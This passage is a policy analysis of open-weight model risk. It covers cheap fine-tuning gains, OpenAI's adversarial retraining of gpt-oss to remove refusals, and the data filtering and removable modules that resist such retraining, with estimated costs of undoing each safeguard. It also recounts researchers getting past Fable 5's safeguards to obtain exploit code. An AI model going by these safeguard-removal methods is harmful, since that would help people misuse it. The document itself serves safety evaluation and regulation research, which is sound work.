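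### Can outsiders do the same?

R1 is good evidence that a cheap change can produce a large gain, but poor evidence that such a change lets anyone escape the rules, because V3's own developer made R1. DeepSeek had an experienced research team, 512 advanced chips for the main runs and detailed knowledge of the base model. It released R1 under its own name, so a testing duty that applied to V3 could have applied to R1 as well. Supporting the objection to release-time rules would require cases in which someone other than the original developer improves the model.

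DeepSeek itself modified other companies' models, fine-tuning six from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning examples generated during R1's development. DeepSeek reports that the resulting models outperformed the original companies' own chat versions. The examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, so the fine-tuning used 0.05 to 0.07 percent as much compute as the original training. For the version with 32 billion weights, that is roughly 2,000 GPU hours, or $4,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. These estimates leave out the cost of generating the examples, though anyone with R1's weights can generate similar ones.

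The survey by Davidson and colleagues includes earlier cases. Microsoft researchers made Orca by fine-tuning one of Meta's models on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with an estimated gain of about 10. Another team had EleutherAI's models write and solve programming puzzles, then fine-tuned them on the solutions that passed an automatic check. The fine-tuning used about 0.04 percent of the original training compute, and the smallest model then outperformed an unmodified one that had taken 22 times as much compute to train.

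So outsiders can add abilities cheaply, although the ones here were all professional researchers. Learning from another model's answers requires a better model to learn from, so it can't improve the largest existing models, as Davidson and colleagues point out. This kind of modification mostly spreads abilities that people can already get elsewhere. A smaller model with some of R1's skill runs on cheaper hardware, but it gives a capable wrongdoer little that R1 doesn't already offer.

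This still weakens any finding that a small model can't do something dangerous. If another company releases a stronger model a year later, modifiers can use its answers to train the small one. Williams and colleagues think the original developers probably can't predict the risks of every possible modification. They also note that a modifier may increase the danger by accident, because a legitimate improvement can also be useful for harm.

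The method behind R1-Zero doesn't need a better model to learn from, so it could in principle take an open-weight model beyond anything already available. It does need hard problems, plenty of compute and a reliable way to check answers, which DeepSeek says is difficult to build for tasks like writing. The method seems likely to improve a model's hacking more than its biology, because software can often test whether an attack on a computer works, while many biological questions need a laboratory. Still, R1 also improved by 12 points on PhD-level science questions, and DeepSeek warns that better reasoning could make dangerous plans more workable.

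### Testing the best version a developer can make

A developer can address this by improving the model before testing it. In strong elicitation, evaluators use their best techniques, including further training, to find out how much skilled people could get a model to do. Davidson and colleagues recommend this for dangerous capabilities.

V3 is a favourable case for the reply. DeepSeek used answers from an early R1 to train V3, so it could have told a regulator before release that further training would make the same base much better at mathematics. A company that has just spent several million dollars on a training run can also afford a test costing about $294,000, though the test would need a separate set of problems for each dangerous field.

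An outside testing body would have found it harder. OpenAI had shown with its o1 model in 2024 that large gains in reasoning were possible, but it had not published the method. Evaluators would have known that V3 might improve a great deal, but not necessarily how to improve it. Evaluators also cannot use techniques that have not been invented yet.

### Setting a safety margin

A developer can allow for future techniques by leaving a buffer below the dangerous level, most simply by making the test easier to trigger. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10 percent of attempts, and reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Even a 10 percent success rate can matter, because someone who makes 20 independent attempts at that rate has an 88 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20), although this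 only helps a user who can recognise which attempt worked.

A developer could also calculate the margin from the compute-equivalent gain it expects. Suppose that a score of 60 on some test marks the dangerous level, and that scores rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. If later techniques are worth a gain of *g*, the margin should be:

margin = 10 × log₁₀(*g*)

A gain of 5 requires a margin of 7 points, so the developer would add protections or withhold the model at a score of 53. With a gain of 20, the margin is 13 points and the limit falls to 47. These numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to estimate both the gain and how scores change with compute. The estimates would also differ by field, because most techniques improve some abilities more than others.

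V3 and R1 show how such a margin can fail. Suppose a score of 70 percent on AIME 2024 were considered dangerous. V3 scored 39.2, so only a margin of 31 points or more would have prevented its release. With a margin of 13 points, the developer would have released V3, and about a month later R1 scored 79.8, above the limit. For repairs to real software, a margin of 8 points would have covered the whole improvement from V3 to R1.

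A developer could avoid the failure in mathematics by using a very wide margin everywhere, but it would then withhold many models that never become dangerous, mostly from ordinary users and researchers. Past gains are the natural basis for choosing a reasonable margin, but they are least useful when someone finds a new kind of training.

### Testing again after release

Regular retesting reduces how much progress a margin has to cover. If a developer tests a model every six months with the newest techniques, the margin only has to cover six months of improvements. This works best for closed models, which the developer can still correct or withdraw. Davidson and colleagues suggest that monitoring how people use a model may also reduce the need for a wide margin.

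For open-weight models, the margin has to cover every improvement people make for as long as they use the model. A poor result in a later test can still help hosts, people defending against misuse, and the developer when it decides whether to publish its next model.

The interval between tests also matters. A six-month schedule starting with V3's release in December 2024 would have put the first retest in June 2025, five months after R1 became available to download.

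## gpt-oss: testing a model after hostile retraining

OpenAI used strong elicitation in 2025 on gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Before publishing the weights, its researchers made versions of the model as dangerous in biology and hacking as they could, and tested them. The company used the results in deciding to release the model.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) contrasts testing gpt-oss after hostile retraining with earlier open-weight releases such as Llama and Gemma, whose developers reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

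### An attacker with a seven-figure budget

The study compared gpt-oss's capabilities with those of models people could already use. It also examined how much, and how easily, someone could raise gpt-oss's scores after release.

Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled team that could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could collect its own data on a dangerous subject and spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing. Even $1 million is more than three times what DeepSeek reported spending on R1's further training. OpenAI's researchers played the part of this team, using the company's best training methods. They made one version of gpt-oss with its refusals removed and others that also received extra training in biology or hacking.

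OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a danger level called "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The policy also covers AI that speeds up AI research, but the researchers left this out of the study because gpt-oss was far from "High" in that area and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

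They compared the altered versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals. They also tested three open-weight models: R1-0528 (DeepSeek's update of R1), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

### What the altered versions could do

| Test | What it measures | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
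|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in procedures that are not online | Lower | Clearly higher |
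| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Virology and other specialist biology | About level on average | 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking contests | Breaking into deliberately flawed software | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Linking several steps of an attack | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

On the Gryphon test, the original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human expert mark of about 20 percent. An ordinary release test, run only on the original, would have missed this ability. The altered version stayed below the experts on laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to the lack of refusals and the use of a web browser.

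Extra training in hacking made little difference. The original model had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures had general causes, such as poor time management or abandoning a promising approach. Other methods of improving the model's performance raised its scores by at most four percentage points.

An attacker can also keep trying. OpenAI fitted a curve to the results to estimate the share of professional contest problems that the model would solve at least once in *k* attempts:

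share solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. A lower value means repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way, so each new attempt adds less. On this curve, the model would need about 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 percent of the problems. That may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws on their own machines, but it would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

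Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open-weight models, without significantly advancing them. They say the findings contributed to the decision to release the model, along with other evidence.

### From one set of weights to many

OpenAI's kind of test concerns every derivative that other people could realistically make. The objection to release-time rules assumes that a duty applies to one set of weights, which is false of a duty to run this kind of test.

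Let *c*(*m*) be the capability of a model *m* in some dangerous field, and let *D*(*b*) be the set of models that someone with budget *b* could make from the released weights, including the unaltered original. The budget covers skill and data as well as money. An ordinary release test measures *c* for the original alone. A worst-case test estimates this instead:

*W*(*b*) = the highest *c*(*m*) of any model *m* in *D*(*b*)

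A regulator could require *W*(*b*) to be below a set limit before a developer publishes the weights. Cheaper modification would then make the rule stricter, because *D*(*b*) would grow and fewer models would pass. The rule could also reduce expected harm by more than *r*(1 − *s*), because withholding a model also prevents harm from its altered copies.

Nobody can test every model in *D*(*b*), so the worst version a tester finds gives only a lower bound on *W*(*b*). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes such tests as giving tighter "upper bounds" on what people could extract. That is true only if the testers are at least as good as everyone who later modifies the model.

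### Hundreds of copies without refusals

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that after the release, people published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with its refusals removed. People also downloaded the larger gpt-oss model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

OpenAI assumed in its test that copies like these would appear, so they don't refute the test, though they would refute a claim that gpt-oss reliably refuses dangerous requests. The researchers had made such a copy themselves, with a refusal rate near zero, and based their assessment on what it and the more heavily trained versions could do.

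A derivative that did much better in biology or hacking than OpenAI's own most dangerous version would be evidence against the test. No such derivative is known, but this supports OpenAI's result only mildly. Most people who remove a model's refusals are not trying to build a more capable model, and few would have the experts or question sets to recognize one if they did.

### Who might do better than OpenAI

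OpenAI's staff were probably better at training gpt-oss than almost anyone outside the company. They also started with a model that had already received extensive training of the kind that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, so a jump that large was less likely. The study is still limited by the budget it assumed. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the study's methods and describes a case it did not cover. A biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which other people could then develop further.

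One well-funded modifier can supply everyone else. The Z.AI and Concordia framework divides modifiers into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like the original developer's, and notes that ordinary users don't need to do anything difficult if someone in a higher group publishes an altered model. A tester should therefore set *b* by the best-funded group likely to publish its work, even if most modifiers spend only a few dollars.

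Wallace and colleagues list other reasons they may have fallen short. Their training data was small and left out some skills, including attacks that use newly discovered software flaws, and they gave the model fairly simple tools. More training on biology texts, including those OpenAI had filtered out of the original training, might also have helped.

The results also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues found that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in hacking. Eight months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working attacks without human guidance, as Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* notes. Someone modifying gpt-oss in 2026 has newer methods and stronger models to learn from, though this doesn't mean that gpt-oss itself became more capable.

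### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI based part of its case for release on marginal risk, the danger a new model adds beyond that of existing ones. If a criminal can download an equally capable model from DeepSeek, withholding gpt-oss prevents little harm.

OpenAI's comparison probably erred on the side of caution by overstating how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to rival models, because the researchers gave gpt-oss extra training and left the rivals as they were. As a result, the study didn't establish how dangerous the rivals could become with extra training.

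The larger problem is that small increases add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a score of 60 on some test marks the dangerous level, the best open-weight model scores 40, and developers treat an increase of 3 points as negligible. If each new model scores 3 points more than the last, the seventh scores 61. Together the developers have passed the dangerous level, though each may have measured honestly and added very little. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

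An absolute limit solves the problem only if every leading developer follows it. Once one company has published a model that scores 61, the next can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing. But a second model may still add to the danger if it is cheaper to run or easier to adapt. Thinking Machines, a US company, considered such differences when it assessed its open-weight models in 2026. It said that finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient".

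### OpenAI as its own judge

METR's review was a partial check on OpenAI. METR made 17 recommendations and counted eight as implemented, though it reports that OpenAI counted nine in its model card. Some of the recommendations improved the study. For example, after METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI corrected an earlier version that had overestimated performance and reran all the models.

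OpenAI set narrow terms for the review. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and its suggestions had to be feasible within 14 business days. It did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

METR also asked OpenAI for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but would not share them. This is a serious gap because o3 was close to the High level. METR notes that o3 had beaten the human experts in all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA. In July 2025 OpenAI had also released ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology. So the finding that altered gpt-oss was generally no better than o3 doesn't establish a wide margin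 of safety, and it relies heavily on the model's difficulty with laboratory procedures.

The strong version of the objection assumes that developers release their models whatever the tests find. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, so it was willing to accept some delay. But it published no threshold, so nobody outside the company can tell which result would have stopped the release.

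### Making openness depend on the result

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that such assessments should determine how open a release is. Their report for the Centre for Future Generations is dated less than a week before OpenAI's study. Under their proposal, most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers whose credentials had been checked could download it, similar to how they get access to medical data in the UK Biobank. Other users could work with it in a closed environment without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open release.

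Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods, ideally together, since people can download a model in any country. Özcan and colleagues illustrate the need for common standards with two releases from May 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of R1-0528, which scored higher on a set of general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues concede that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests, so the example is better evidence that companies differ in caution than that R1-0528 was dangerous.

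The Z.AI and Concordia framework has a similar three-zone scheme. A developer may publish the weights in full if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and altered versions, including those with refusals removed. In the middle zone the developer restricts or stages access, and in the worst zone it suspends the release. This is close to a limit on *W*(*b*), although the limit depends on an overall judgement that also covers how well society can withstand misuse.

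If one researcher approved for a restricted download leaks the weights, the release becomes open and the developer can't reverse it. Access through the developer's own servers avoids this, but users lose much of the independence that makes open weights attractive.

A small company may also be unable to afford anything like OpenAI's testing. The framework recommends simpler evaluations for models well below the leading closed ones. That seems reasonable for now, though Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models could reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

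### Have other developers followed?

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examined the documents for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI had reported testing altered versions of its models. The others, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft, mentioned no such tests, though Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have run tests without publishing them. They also found no standard procedure for these tests, which makes results from different companies hard to compare.

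The most similar published test from 2026 is by Thinking Machines, which released Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in July. The company trained versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found that these versions gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models could give. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release.

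Thinking Machines' account of this work gives no scores, so readers can't check how close the altered models came to existing ones. It describes versions trained to comply but doesn't mention extra training in biology or hacking, so the test may have been less demanding than OpenAI's. In *Inkling*, a note on the release, software developer Willison (2026) also found the model card much shorter than those US laboratories usually provide. The company did hold back Inkling-Small's weights for about two weeks to finish testing, and it has promised more detailed release criteria, including conditions for stopping.

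The framework Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI calls worst-case tests with hostile retraining a "necessary step" for open-weight releases. It presents GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, as an example of staged release. Z.AI first gave access to selected security partners, then to more users, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. But the framework doesn't report any results from retraining GLM-5.3 for harm.

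## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous text out of the training data

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss estimated how dangerous altered copies could become, but it didn't make them any harder to produce. If a developer can make retraining expensive, premise 2 of the objection no longer holds, and work done before release also reduces the harm from copies that other people change later. Let *r′* be the fraction by which a safeguard cuts the harm from changed copies. The total reduction is then:

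reduction = *r*(1 − *s*) + *r′s*

With the earlier invented values (*s* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.5), the reduction was 15 percent. An *r′* of only 0.2 would raise it to 29 percent.

The most durable method so far is to remove text about a dangerous subject from the training data, so the model never learns about that subject. Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI, had long been interested in the idea, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Her lab tested it with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and researchers at Oxford, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

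### The filter and the models

The filter worked in two stages. First, software searched every training document for key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. More than 90 percent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms, and the filter kept them. A small classifier then judged whether each remaining document concerned biological threats or ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much compute as training the model.

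O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch that differed only in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on the unfiltered data. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training data and 9 percent of the data for a shorter final phase. For a milder version, they used the classifier in the final phase and removed about 5 percent of the documents there.

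The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions that relate to biological threats but are harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the questions right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer correctly from the choices alone, and in a second version they scored each choice separately so that the model couldn't compare them. On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

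The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much data could still have effects that standard tests miss.

### Why missing knowledge costs more to restore

The researchers then retrained the models on the kind of text that the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of text. The filtered models resisted this retraining far better than models whose developers added safeguards after the main training. Modifiers can typically undo those safeguards within several hundred steps.

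Refusing is a single habit that covers many subjects, and a model that refuses still has the knowledge in its weights. Earlier research that O'Brien and colleagues quote describes fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. A few dozen examples can undo the habit for many subjects at once, because the model only has to learn to answer. Knowledge left out of the training data consists of thousands of separate facts, and learning one doesn't usually teach the model the others. To add that knowledge later, someone has to find text that covers those facts and train the model on all of it.

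One experiment supports this explanation. The researchers retrained the filtered models, along with models protected by circuit breaking, on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking is a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous material. It quickly stopped working, so those models must still have had the knowledge. The filtered models' scores didn't change. Filtering could therefore keep working when people accidentally weaken safeguards by modifying a model.

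The explanation also implies that filtering will fail to prevent behavior that takes no specialist knowledge, such as swearing or going along with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic content, and found that these models didn't consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. Filtering would therefore do little to prevent sexual role-play or scam messages.

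### The price in dollars

Retraining a model for ten thousand steps is inexpensive, even though it takes many more steps than a run of a few hundred. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one full retraining run from the *Deep Ignorance* study takes close to 10 hours on an advanced chip and costs about $50. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues stress that the models resisted retraining throughout the run, whereas Maiwald and colleagues treat the full run as roughly what it takes to restore the lost ability.

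O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much training in absolute terms. Anyone who can manage 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill for thousands more. They think getting the data may be the real obstacle. The test they used and its accompanying text collections cost over $200,000 to make, and that material is fairly harmless. They therefore suggest that collecting good data for retraining could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. Dangerous text may be even harder to assemble.

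That is plausible for someone who starts with nothing, though much of the $200,000 may have paid for writing test questions, which someone modifying a model doesn't need. The cost of data can also disappear as soon as someone publishes a suitable collection. Casper and colleagues, whose 2026 survey has the same two lead authors as *Deep Ignorance*, write that it is unclear whether obtaining data is a meaningful bottleneck.

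In biology, some of the data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, and then retrained them on the removed proteins.

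The filter worked at first. Between the smallest and largest model sizes, filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins. However, the loss came mostly from one family of viruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some others. An average score could therefore hide a failure on the viruses that a regulator cares about most.

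Retraining then restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, it cost between $47 and $79 and only slightly reduced performance on other proteins. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable". It adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

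### Would it cost more for a larger model?

Filtering itself seems to become more effective as models grow, because unfiltered models improve at the removed subject faster with size than filtered ones do. Maiwald and colleagues found this in protein models and cite two studies that found it in language models, the larger of which included models with up to 5 billion weights. The 6.9-billion-weight models in *Deep Ignorance* are still the largest in the tests Maiwald and colleagues discuss. By the rule of thumb, training each one took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/400 of the EU threshold. O'Brien and colleagues didn't train them to chat or follow instructions, and stopped training when the unfiltered model answered half the questions in the original biology test correctly.

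How the price of restoring an ability changes with size is less certain. Computing in the protein study cost about $3.30 per 10^18 FLOP, which allows some rough estimates for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold:

| Assumption | Computing cost of restoring the ability |
|---|---|
| Same share of the original compute as in the largest protein model (0.25 to 0.42 percent) | $80,000 to $140,000 |
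| Same share as the full run in *Deep Ignorance* (0.055 percent) | About $18,000 |
| Same number of tokens as in *Deep Ignorance*, with 37 billion active weights as in DeepSeek's V3 | About $220 |

The last row is for a model the size of V3. V3 took only a third of that compute to train, but the price would be the same for any model with as many active weights. These estimates exclude data and labour, and they differ by a factor of several hundred because the experiments don't show which assumption is right. In the protein models, the share of the original tokens needed for recovery rose with model size, but Maiwald and colleagues note that an earlier study of language models found otherwise. A capable model may also learn more from each document, which would favour the lowest estimate.

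### Dangerous text supplied by the user

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well. Models with circuit breaking resisted using the abstracts to answer, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who retrained the model and then supplied the abstract with each question.

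O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if it only repeats what its user could have found with a search engine. This is reasonable when the answer is in a single abstract, but less reassuring when a task requires knowing what to look for and combining many sources. Human experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues expect that models with more knowledge will too, though they know of no direct test. If they are right, a model trained without the dangerous text would be safer than one trained on it, even with internet access, but nobody has measured how much safer.

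### Biology and hacking

Filtering is well suited to biology because much of the dangerous knowledge is specialised and appears in a small share of documents. A company can remove papers on enhancing viruses and still sell a good assistant for law, accounting or programming. Biologists lose the most, since vaccine research uses much of the same literature.

Hacking overlaps much more with ordinary work. A programmer who repairs a security flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, and a model learns about such flaws from the same code, bug reports and manuals that make it useful for programming. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem for filtering. A filter strict enough to remove hacking skill might also remove the programming ability that many customers pay for. Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because it lets a model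 improve by practice, without reading any text about hacking.

Open-weight models are also close to the best closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two of them, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. People would not need to modify GLM-5.2 to get its help, because it refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

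Even in biology, whether filtering works depends on how the developer does it. OpenAI removed some biology text from gpt-oss's training data, but Casper and colleagues interpret OpenAI's own study as showing that the filter was ineffective. They conclude from the research so far that filtering out a whole scientific field has a more lasting effect than filtering out a narrow topic. A company would prefer the narrow filter, because the model loses less knowledge.

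### Removable modules

Filtering also forces a developer to choose one set of abilities for all users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this. The researchers, from AE Studio and Anthropic, add small modules to a model, one for each sensitive subject. During training, text about virology always changes the virology module but only sometimes changes the shared core. Deleting the module then removes most of what the model learned about virology. A company could publish the model without that module and keep the complete version on its own servers for vetted researchers.

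In one experiment, the team trained a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering the data, and much better when the sensitive documents were only partly labelled, as they would be in practice. The method also needs only one training run, so producing five versions of a model takes a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered ones. In a separate series of models with up to 5 billion weights, removing a module had a larger effect in larger models, as filtering does.

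The cybersecurity result gives little evidence about the model's ability to hack. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the text of cybersecurity research papers, and ordinary code stayed in the core.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited this work in a July 2026 post on Anthropic's position on open-weight models. He wrote only that there "may be promising methods" for making such models safer, and that testing should determine whether the risk can be reduced. Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of AE Studio, went further in a press release (AE Studio, 2026). He said that the model behaved as if it had never learned the information, even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in.

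Roland and colleagues simulated those attackers by retraining on only about 0.5 million tokens per subject, around 600 times less than in the *Deep Ignorance* test. At the protein study's prices, one pass through that much text costs about five cents, even for the model with 5 billion weights. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect partial recovery with substantially more data or compute. The experiment shows that a deleted module is harder to restore than knowledge suppressed after training, but it doesn't show that deletion would withstand a determined attacker.

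### Other options for open-weight models

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems for open-weight models in five areas: filtering training data, training models to resist tampering, testing altered models, releasing models gradually, and tracing a model's origin and changes. Gradual release includes some unusual ideas, such as running part of a model on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's, or making a model run only on approved hardware. Most of these are at an early stage. Casper and colleagues say it isn't clear that anyone can make models resistant enough to tampering to create a meaningful barrier to misuse.

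AISI's researchers are a little more optimistic. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* identifies two techniques as most important: filtering training data to reduce the risk, and audits with full access to the weights to measure it. The two should be used together, because only an audit that includes retraining the model can establish how long a filter's protection lasts.

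RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the researcher Steph Guerra, places less emphasis on protecting the model itself. Her team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove safeguards from several open-weight models, and she is unsure whether developers will ever make models truly resistant to tampering. She would add barriers elsewhere, such as having companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests, a check that still works after someone has altered a model.

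### A retraining cost that a rule could require

Legislators could write resistance to tampering into a rule as a minimum cost. The worst-case test described earlier estimates *W*(*b*), the highest dangerous capability that someone with budget *b* could get out of a model. If *L* is the limit that a regulator considers acceptable, the retraining cost is:

*K* = the smallest budget *b* at which *W*(*b*) reaches *L*

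The rule would require *K* to be above a stated amount before a developer publishes the weights. If the model had dangerous knowledge, refusals alone wouldn't be enough to meet the rule, because *K* would then be a few dollars.

The result depends heavily on who does the retraining. Casper and colleagues note that inventors of safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but other researchers then break the same safeguards within several hundred steps. Testers should therefore be independent of the developer and free to choose their methods. They should continue until the model crosses the limit, because a test that stops earlier shows only that *K* is higher than the amount spent.

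The testers also need realistic data, which the developer already has from filtering out the dangerous documents. Maiwald and colleagues retrained their models on this kind of material. If the developer supplies the data, the test measures how much computing and skill it takes to alter the model. A regulator could separately estimate how much effort it takes to collect the data, and revise that estimate if someone publishes a similar collection. The testers should also run a version in which the altered model can look things up, because filtering is weakest in that case.

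The required amount is best stated in FLOP and tokens, because a dollar buys more computing every year. *K* is easier to define in a laboratory than in a rule. Researchers can say that a small model has recovered when it matches an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, but no company will train a second frontier model for comparison, so a regulator would have to set *L* as an absolute score for each field.

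The difficult decision is how high to set the minimum. In its test of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing. The safeguards in *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study fall short of that by a factor of about 10,000 if the attacker already has the data. A $1 million minimum would, for now, keep any model with dangerous knowledge closed unless its developer invented a much better safeguard. A $100 minimum would stop very few people, and those it stopped could download a modified copy from someone who had paid.

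Accidental changes call for a much lower standard, which developers can already meet. A rule could require that ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated material not restore a dangerous ability. The filtered models passed that test, but the models with circuit breaking did not.

Requiring disclosure would be even less burdensome. Several large developers say that they filter harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none explains precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. A rule could require developers who cite a filter as a reason for publishing a model's weights to report how much retraining it took to undo the filter's effect.

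## Claude Fable 5: switching off a closed model

A developer can withdraw a closed model after release but not an open-weight one, so open-weight models need safeguards that last. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from all customers worldwide on the same day that the US government restricted them. The objection to release-time rules has much less force for closed models, because the weights stay private and the developer can still correct problems that pre-release tests missed.

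### The suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to its Project Glasswing partners, a small number of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

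Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

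Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide by the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to watch for and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models, and report malicious use to the government.

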